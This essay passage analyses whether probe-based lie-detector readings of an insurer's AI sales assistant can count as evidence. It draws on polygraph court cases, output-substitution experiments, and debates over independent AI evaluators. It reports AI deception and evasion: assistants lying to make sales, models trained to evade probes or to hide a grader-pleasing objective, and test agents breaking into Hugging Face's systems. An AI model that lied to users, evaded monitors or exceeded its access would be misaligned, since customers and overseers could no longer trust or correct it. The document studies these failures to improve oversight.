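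The problem of selection applies to probes too, and the cases from Matte's firm illustrate it. If each lawyer had told the court only about a pass, the courts would have seen three passes and no failures, although the firm had failed almost all of its defence clients. Orne's psychological point doesn't apply to probes, because a probe can work even if the language model doesn't fear detection.

### Privately arranged tests in American courts

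The closest precedent for the insurer's defence is the case of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran companies that arranged psychiatric care for nursing-home patients and billed public health insurance for it. Prosecutors accused him of deliberately using billing codes that paid too much. He replied that the codes were confusing and any errors were made in good faith, and he offered a lie-detection test based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain.

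Judge Stranch's opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012) describes how Semrau's lawyer contacted Steven Laken, the head of a company that sold lie-detection scans, who agreed to test Semrau and testify for free. Laken and the lawyer wrote the key questions together without telling the prosecution. The first scan, on billing codes, indicated that Semrau was not deceptive. The second, on charges for a medical test, indicated that he was. Laken blamed fatigue, shortened the questions and repeated the second scan 13 days later, which indicated that Semrau was not deceptive.

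The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeals court upheld the decision on two separate grounds. The first was Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires expert evidence to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Laken reported accuracy between 86% and 97% in laboratory studies, but accuracy fell to 71% in a more realistic study, and nobody knew the error rate for real accusations. Stranch was especially troubled by the third scan. Laken had explained away the failed scan by saying that the method very often judged truthful people to be lying, and she pointed out that this explanation could justify retesting anyone until they passed.

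The other ground was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The prosecution didn't know about the test, so the magistrate judge had reasoned that Semrau "risked nothing because the results would never have been released had he failed". The scan could also only show whether he had been truthful overall, not whether he had answered any particular question truthfully. The insurer's 0.18 has the same weakness because it is an average over the whole reply.

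The appeals court decided only whether the trial judge had acted within his discretion, so another judge could perhaps have admitted the scan. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) endorses the decision given what was then known about fMRI lie detection, so the answer could change if the science improves.

Other federal appeals courts have been wary of tests that one side arranges alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Polygraphs*, a guide for prosecutors, cites *United States v. Pettigrew* (1996) for the view that such tests are "almost never admissible" under Rule 403. The court in *United States v. Piccinonna* (1989) was more permissive. It allowed a polygraph result if both sides had agreed in advance to admit it. It also allowed one side to use a result to support or attack a witness's testimony, but only if it first gave the other side notice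 and a fair chance to have its own expert ask substantially the same questions.

In its one decision on polygraph evidence, *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban that applied even when the defence had not chosen the examiner. Edward Scheffer, an airman working as a drug informant, passed a polygraph test in which he denied using drugs, but his urine test then came back positive for methamphetamine. A military examiner had conducted the polygraph, but Military Rule of Evidence 707 still barred the result. Eight of the nine justices voted to uphold the rule, and Justice Thomas's opinion called it a reasonable response to scientific disagreement about whether polygraphs work. Only three justices joined Thomas in arguing that such evidence would also intrude on the jury's job of judging who is telling the truth. The other four who upheld the rule, in an opinion by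 Justice Kennedy, doubted that a total ban was wise.

The decision allows lawmakers to ban lie-detector evidence but doesn't require them to. Bellin (2008), in *The Significance (If Any) for the Federal Criminal Justice System*, reports most federal appeals courts had abandoned automatic exclusion by then, and a few courts had found particular polygraph tests reliable enough to admit. He expected hearsay to become the main obstacle, because a lie-detector expert relies on statements made outside court and offers them as true. The insurer might escape this objection because everyone agrees the assistant's statement was false, and the insurer wants to use it only to show what the assistant believed.

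The insurer might cite Justice Stevens's dissent in *Scheffer*, which argued that passing a polygraph deserves more trust than failing one. He relied on research suggesting that polygraphs more often fail truthful people than pass liars. Probes set to a 1% false-alarm rate have the opposite tendency: they miss deception more often than they flag honest answers. Suppose a polygraph wrongly fails 30% of truthful people and passes 10% of liars. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.10, or 7, in favour of truthfulness. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest answers and misses 30% of lies has the same balanced accuracy, but its clean readings have a ratio of only 0.90 / 0.30, or 3. Stevens's argument therefore gives no support to clean readings from these probes.

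None of these decisions would bind a British court or ombudsman, and most come from criminal cases. Their reasoning still applies to the insurer, which arranged its test without telling the customer and could have withheld a bad result.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A private test of a model can be weaker evidence than a private test of a person, even if the two tests have the same published error rates. Semrau's lawyer could choose the examiner and help write the questions, but he could not change how his client's brain worked. An AI supplier may have trained its model with the same probe it later offers as evidence.

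In other respects, the model is a better test subject than Semrau was. Laken conceded that his scans could show only whether Semrau believed what he was saying in the scanner, years after the events. Engineers who have the right version of the model and the full prompt can recompute the activations for the disputed reply. They can also repeat the measurement without fatigue affecting it. Semrau complained of fatigue after two scans, and one study found that fatigue could lower the method's accuracy by almost 25 percentage points.

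The opponent's own test that *Piccinonna* required for polygraphs should therefore be easier to arrange for a model than for a person. But the customer can't run one unless the insurer or its supplier gives his expert access. Without that access, repeatability helps only the insurer. Semrau needed another appointment for his third scan, and Laken's testimony revealed the failed result that had led to it, whereas an engineer can run a thousand variations of a probe overnight and keep one.

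A criminal defendant also has a constitutional right to present a defence, which was the basis of Stevens's dissent. An insurer resisting a £3,000 claim has much less at stake, so excluding an unreliable test would harm it less.

### When missing results count against the insurer

The customer might ask a court to assume that any results the insurer won't show were bad for it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality.

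Modern American courts are more careful about lost electronic records. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), the duty to preserve them begins when a party should expect litigation. If the party then loses records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. It can presume that the records were unfavourable, or let a jury do so, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, so even serious carelessness isn't enough.

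If the insurer's system routinely erased test logs before anyone complained, a federal court would therefore have no basis for that presumption. Deleting four flagged results after the complaint could support it. The old version of the assistant may matter even more than the logs, because no expert can repeat the test if the insurer overwrites that version during an update.

If a party disobeys a court order to disclose existing records, Rule 37 lets the court treat the disputed facts as proved. Without an order, how much a refusal counts against the party depends on what innocent reasons it might have. In the five-probe example, if the assistant had lied and the insurer had found one clean reading to report, the other four results would include a flag more than 99% of the time, compared with only about 5% if the assistant had made an honest error. An insurer with an honest assistant would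 nearly always gain by publishing all five results, so its refusal would be suspicious unless it had another reason, such as protecting a supplier's trade secrets.

Records that never existed are harder to interpret. Stranch's opinion cites earlier cases in which a jury could infer from missing medical notes that a doctor had not provided a service. That inference made sense because insurers expected providers to document their work, and an audit letter had reminded Semrau of this. Engineers have no comparable custom of logging every run of a probe, so a missing log is weaker evidence against them.

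Excluding lie-detector evidence can also weaken the duty to disclose it. In *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995), which the Department of Justice's guide describes, a prosecutor had not disclosed that a government witness failed a polygraph. The Supreme Court found no breach of the prosecutor's duty, because state law made the result inadmissible and disclosing it could not have directly affected the trial. The guide still advises federal prosecutors to disclose such failures, since many federal courts no longer exclude polygraphs automatically. If courts refused to hear any probe readings, companies might have less obligation to reveal unfavourable ones.

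### A report without a witness

The insurer has offered a one-page report and no expert for the customer to question. A proposed US rule on machine-generated evidence, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would deal with evidence of this kind. It is unrelated to the military rule of the same number that banned Scheffer's polygraph.

The proposal applies when a party offers a machine's output without an expert and the same output from a human witness would have to satisfy Rule 702. The court could admit the output only if it met that rule's standards of sufficient data and reliable, properly applied methods. The proposal would exempt simple scientific instruments. It would surely cover a probe's verdict on whether an assistant lied, since a human expert offering the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702.

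The rule is not in force. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. If the rule-making committees, the Supreme Court and Congress all let it through, it would take effect in December 2027 at the earliest under the usual timetable.

The proposed rule would do more to close a loophole than to raise the standard, because the insurer could already expect a challenge under Rule 702 if one of its engineers testified. Under either rule, a judge might ask for the probe's error rate and never learn that the engineers had tried four other probes, unless someone asked.

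### Whether an outsider could spot a substitution

An insurer willing to cheat could also report a genuine score from a different reply. Goyal and colleagues studied a simple version of this, in which a developer answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different input.

The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that take five numbers and give a yes-or-no answer. For each of the auditor's inputs, they prepared an honest response and a substituted one. The substitute came from the nearest input that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence, which made the switch hard to notice. They then trained a detector to tell honest responses from substituted ones and tested it on classifiers that were not used in its training.

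When the detector could see only the input and the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many examples it had, because either answer could be correct for a classifier the auditor doesn't know. Seeing the raw score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input a further 0.05, probably because it retained more information about what the classifier had actually received. With full access, the average AUROC was about 0.69.

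The insurer's 0.18 is about as hard to check as the bare yes or no. Nothing in the number links it to the customer's conversation, so even an expert couldn't detect a switch by reading it. The activations would give an expert more to check. But a test with an AUROC of 0.69 still ranks an honest response and a substituted one in the wrong order about three times in ten, and these classifiers were tiny compared with a language model.

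The cheating in the experiment was also fairly crude, because the internal values were real but came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to change an answer. They add that catching such a fake would take a sophisticated detector and consistency checks across many samples, but they didn't test this.

### Outside investigators on the company's terms

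The insurer could answer these suspicions by bringing in an outside investigator, but it would then have to decide what to let that person see. AI developers have recently faced this decision in much more serious circumstances. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour.

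Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and list its limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, and covered the period before and after in its own report. The investigators' report gives a wider range, June 26 to July 13.

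The investigation still had value despite the restrictions, and it produced a 91-page analysis. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where noted. This statement helps readers judge the redactions. The insurer's customer can't do the same, because nothing on the page shows what was left out. Readers of the report still can't tell from the statement what the investigators would have found with more time, other questions or access to the model.

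A company can also decide who tests its models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest Claude model to a leading British safety institute.

Companies and their evaluators are still arguing about who controls publication. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

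Both companies gave Reuters a different account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it doesn't ask to approve whole reports but does remove confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

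The companies reasonably worry that evaluators who work inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. But a source told Reuters that the information a developer wants to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risks. One contract Reuters saw could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If an investigator working for the insurer signed similar terms, the insurer might be able to classify as confidential the number of probes its engineers had tried.

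## What could restore the weight of a clean reading

The insurer's probe caught 60% of lies in the imaginary trial, with 1% false alarms. Under the assumptions behind the discount, if the assistant lied, there is a 20% chance (a) that training had shaped it to read clean, and the probe misses 95% of lies from a shaped assistant (m). If the engineers tried one probe, 51% of lies get a clean reading. If they tried five independent probes, about 94% get at least one. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is about 72%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Someone who started at even odds would still put the chance that the assistant had lied at 42%.

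A safeguard is useful if it improves one of those numbers or replaces a guess with a measurement.

### Known lies and known mistakes

A laboratory that tests blood for a drug also tests a sample known to contain the drug. If that sample comes back negative, nobody trusts the other negatives. The insurer could likewise run its probe on known lies from the same assistant. These positive controls would support the detection premise by giving a hit rate for the model in dispute.

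Engineers could adapt the trivia tests that Cooney and colleagues built. They would ask the assistant about 200 policy clauses under a neutral prompt and keep the clauses it explained correctly. They would then ask about those clauses again, with an instruction to say whatever would close the sale, and use the false answers as controls.

Testing the probe on lies from the finished assistant also gives evidence about its training. Suppose the probe flags six out of ten. If training had shaped the assistant so that the probe missed 95% of its lies, that many flags would occur only about three times in a million. An investigator could therefore set *a* close to zero for lies like the controls without seeing any training records.

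However, lies told on instruction may not resemble the lie in dispute, and probes that did well on instructed lies mostly failed on lies that models had been trained to tell. The engineers could instead put the assistant under sales pressure without telling it to lie, and count its false answers as lies where its written reasoning mentioned the exclusion. But that would miss any lie it told without mentioning the exclusion in its reasoning. They could also train a copy of the assistant to lie for sales, although the copy would then be a different model. Some models don't lie consistently enough to train detectors on, and Cooney and colleagues dropped one model organism for this reason.

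The number of controls matters too. The strong hope needs a likelihood ratio of 19, which means a miss rate of no more than about 5.2%. To be 95% confident of that, the insurer would need 56 known lies with no misses, or 90 with one miss. Strict thresholds also take a lot of data to set. Cundy and Gleave had about 300 validation examples for their detector, and would have needed thousands to choose a threshold so strict that it caught fewer than half of lies.

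The insurer would also need a set of known mistakes, because the usual 1% false-alarm rate is measured on ordinary requests. Engineers could collect them by giving the assistant badly drafted clauses that it misreads even when it has nothing to sell. If the probe flagged 30% of those mistakes, the ratio from the original trial would fall from 2.5 to 1.75.

With both sets of controls, the customer could ignore the threshold and look at the score itself. Suppose 20 of 100 known lies scored between 0.15 and 0.20, but only 10 of 100 known mistakes did. A score of 0.18 would then fall in a range twice as common among lies as among mistakes, and the insurer's "pass" would count against the insurer. Cundy and Gleave's evasive model shows that this could happen, since its replies scored below the threshold but above truthful ones. But with counts as small as those in the example, much of the difference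 could be chance.

### A probe built after the weights are fixed

A supplier can't train a model to pass a probe nobody has built yet. The insurer could therefore have an outside expert build one after training ends. To show that nobody altered the model in the meantime, the supplier would publish a cryptographic hash of its weights (the numbers set during training). A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The customer would still need service logs to show this was the version he talked to.

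A new probe supports the training premise by lowering m, because it may catch lies that the old probe missed. If m fell from 95% to 50%, a single test with a 60% hit rate would have a ratio of 2.4 instead of 1.9, close to the 2.5 for an assistant known to be unshaped. A new probe also supports the reporting premise, because the insurer no longer chooses the probe.

Studies of toxicity and flattery suggest that new probes may work after training, but Cooney and colleagues fitted new probes to each model they had trained to lie and still missed most of the lies. To improve detection, they suggest probes that read several layers at once and detectors trained on a varied collection of model organisms. They also suggest using reinforcement learning to teach a model to confess when asked whether it lied. A supplier that did this would again be training the model on its response to a lie test, so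 an investigator would need to know about it.

The expert may not need to see much of the model. Goyal and colleagues found that access to the hidden layer nearest the output brought most of the benefit for detecting lies. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, a larger probe helped, but more layers did not always help. They also cite an earlier study in which probes with access to a model's internals only slightly outperformed detectors without that access. A supplier worried about trade secrets could therefore offer activations from a single layer, and the expert would lose little. Goyal and colleagues caution that their results are a lower bound, since better methods might get more out of the same access.

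### A protocol registered before the test

Medical researchers register a trial before it starts so that they can't choose afterwards which result to report. The insurer and the customer could do the same by filing a protocol with a third party before anyone scores the disputed reply. It would specify the model version, the probe, the layer and the full prompt, including the policy wording. It would also limit the scoring to the tokens of the false sentence, fix how the expert will interpret each possible score, and require publication of the result, whatever it is.

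This safeguard supports only the reporting premise. It rules out the possibility that the reading is the best of five, which raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.9, and it requires almost no resources.

Registration fails if the engineers have already run the test in private and register the version that passed. Having an outside expert build the probe after registration solves this problem, as does choosing at random among several acceptable layers and probes after both sides have signed. A log of earlier runs would also help, but the insurer controls it.

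### Records of how the supplier trained the model

Training records can help estimate *a*. The most useful would show what earned a reward, whether any detector's result had affected a reward or the choice of training examples, and what the supplier changed when it noticed a problem. If the records lowered *a* from 20% to 2%, the ratio for a single test with the insurer's probe would rise from 1.9 to 2.4.

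A supplier's promise to keep lie detectors away from its graders is weaker evidence than a record of the rewards. The supplier could break the promise by accident, as OpenAI broke its own policy on grading written reasoning, and an outsider could find out only by seeing the rewards.

One outside group is about to see rewards of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the team will see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and whatever reasoning is available.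 OpenAI's own description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also mentions training data and records of interventions. Someone with this access could probably establish whether a lie detector had influenced the rewards in a particular run. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, proposes a method for analysing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour, which is the question *a* stands for in the case of the insurer's assistant.

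Saved checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in training, allow a more direct test. An expert could run the same probe on the same kind of known lies at each checkpoint. If the probe caught 60% of the lies at the start of sales training and 10% at the end, something in between had made them harder to detect, even if there was no sign of it in the paperwork. Apollo Research reports that earlier work with OpenAI found models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. A fall in the hit rate wouldn't prove intent. The supplier may also have deleted the early checkpoints to save space.

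The customer might also doubt that the records belong to this model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The supplier hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and a verifier checks that they fit together. One check relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so a checkpoint carries traces of the data that came immediately before it. The methods caught many kinds of false record in the paper's experiments, but the language models tested were far smaller than a commercial assistant.

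Even a perfect proof of this kind could fail to show the customer that a lie detector had influenced the training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector affected only which labeller judged each pair of replies. The training data would record which reply won, so a verifier could confirm that the model had learned from exactly that data without discovering that a detector had helped to choose the winners.

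### Who gets to look inside

Marks and colleagues tested how much access an investigator needs in a 2025 auditing game. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please the programs that grade replies during training, and to refuse to admit it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, but a team that could only send the model text through its public interface did not. An assistant that had learned to pursue a sales target would be a similar case, and a customer with only a chat window would have the same limited access as the team that failed. This was a single game with few teams, so it can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

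Companies have begun to give some outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of the model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish.

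OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to that. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

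Restrictions on talking to staff could matter a lot in a dispute about training. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a lie detector once helped to filter the sales data. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research could not publish that unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where such a remark might also appear.

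The right to report refusals is valuable in itself. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. If an assessor of the insurer's supplier reported that it had asked for the reward logs and been refused, the customer could reasonably raise *a*. He would have no reason to do so if the contract kept the refusal secret.

Independence also depends on money. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the work of its other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.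 Polygraph examiners who depend on defence lawyers for work raise a similar worry.

Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's assessors, analyses models' internals and seems the best equipped of the four to build an independent probe. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If its probes guide changes to the training, a later clean reading from the same probes will not be independent of that training. It would be safer to use different probes for improving a model and for testing it impartially.

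None of these assessors is investigating a customer's complaint, but their reports could still help the insurer. A published finding that no detector had influenced a model's rewards would lower *a* for every company that built on that model, though it would not cover any training those companies had added.

### Evidence that does not come from a probe

The insurer could also test whether the prospect of a sale affects the assistant's answer. Its engineers would replay the conversation 200 times with the version of the assistant that served the customer. In half of the replays, the customer would be deciding whether to buy. In the other half, he would say that he bought the policy last week and only wants to understand it. If the assistant got the exclusion wrong about 30 times in 100 in both halves, it was probably misreading the clause. If it got it wrong 30 times when a sale was possible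 and once when it was not, the prospect of a sale was affecting the answer.

This comparison changes the odds that the discount formula starts from, but it doesn't change the formula itself or support any of the three premises. Suppose, to use invented figures, that equal error rates turn up in 80% of cases of honest error and 10% of cases of lying. Finding equal rates would then have a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of honest error, far higher than the insurer's probe can give.

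A difference between the two halves is harder to interpret, because either a lie or a sales reflex would produce it. The assistant might also recognise the replays as a test. The engineers must also avoid changing the belief they are trying to measure. Cooney and colleagues consider it fairly safe to start a model's reply for it with neutral words such as "The answer is", but warn that an opening containing part of the answer may alter what the model believes. Starting the assistant's reply with "Because you were diagnosed recently" would reveal the exclusion.

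Internal documents can support either side. A reward scheme based on policies sold makes a lie more likely from the outset. A complaints log showing that forty customers had received the same wrong answer, some of them long after buying, would suggest an honest misreading by the assistant. The insurer would also have to explain why it had left the assistant running.

If the assistant writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may be the best single piece of evidence, especially if the insurer saved it at the time, but it could become less useful. Cooney and colleagues expect reasoning to become harder to monitor if more capable models get better at controlling what they write in it, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its latest model's reasoning had already become harder to monitor.

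### Which safeguard would change the estimate most

The table applies the safeguards to the insurer's reading, starting from even odds. All the inputs are assumptions from the examples above, and each row is independent of the others unless noted.

| Safeguard and outcome | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 42% |
| Training records lower a to 2% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Registered protocol, one test | 1.9 | 34% |
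| New independent probe, 60% hit rate, m falls to 50%, one test | 2.4 | 30% |
| Registered protocol and training records | 2.4 | 29% |
| New probe catches 90% of closely matched known lies, one test | 9.9 | 9% |
| New probe catches 5% of closely matched known lies, one test | 1.04 | 49% |
| Original reading, plus equal error rates with and without a sale | 11 | 8% |
| Original reading, plus errors almost only when a sale is possible | 0.3 | 77% |

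The last row assumes that this pattern turns up in 20% of honest errors and 90% of lies.

Replaying the conversation changes the estimate most, and can raise or lower it. It is also cheap, and the insurer needs only the right version of the model from its supplier. Positive controls have the next largest effect. They might show that the probe is good enough to rely on or that the reading is worthless, and an insurer confident in its probe should be willing to run them.

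Training records help little here, because a probe that misses 40% of ordinary lies is weak however the supplier trained the model. They matter much more with a good probe. If the independent probe caught 90% of instructed lies but there were no matched controls for sales lies, a would stay at 20% and the ratio for one test would be 3.7. Lowering a to 2% would raise the ratio to 8.5 and cut the chance of a lie from 21% to 11%. The insurer should spend its money on a better probe first, then pursue its supplier's records.

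### What a claim of under 5% would require

Even the best rows fall short of the strong hope's 95% confidence. Cooney and colleagues sketch what reaching it would take, using the example claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control by copying itself elsewhere. Nobody can observe this directly, so they break the claim into smaller ones, with evidence for each and assumptions that connect them. In the insurer's case, the claim would be that there is less than a 5% probability that the assistant believed the exclusion applied.

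The main evidence would be a miss rate from a contest between two teams. A red team builds models that lie, and a blue team tries to catch the lies without raising too many false alarms. The argument for giving weight to a clean reading also needs reasons to think that the miss rate is at least as high in the contest as in real use. Cooney and colleagues find three gaps in this argument.

The red team has to prove that its models are lying, which limits it to lies that somebody can detect. Making a belief visible to one method may also make it easier for other methods to find, in which case the blue team's job would be easier than an investigator's. The insurer is better placed than a developer looking for secret goals, because the exclusion was in the assistant's instructions.

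Another gap is that a capable model might recognise the contest and lie more obviously there than it does with customers. Cooney and colleagues think this may be easier to deal with in lie detection than in other safety tests, because a red team can measure whether a lie got past the detector and train its models to evade it as well as they can. That would leave a model less room to hold back. But such training might disturb the beliefs that the red team has to prove the model holds.

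A red team has fewer resources than a leading developer, so it may still put less pressure on the detector than real training does. It could compensate by training against the detector directly or by trying many more kinds of model, though nobody knows how far that can make up for the smaller scale. The insurer's own tuning on old sales chats is a small job, so the insurer could repeat it several times and test each result. It could not repeat its supplier's training, and for that stage it would depend on whatever the supplier or an embedded assessor was willing to publish.

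Cooney and colleagues doubt that anyone can make this argument with high confidence today. They expect several rounds of such contests, with better detectors each time, and say it is unclear whether a fully satisfactory argument will ever be possible.
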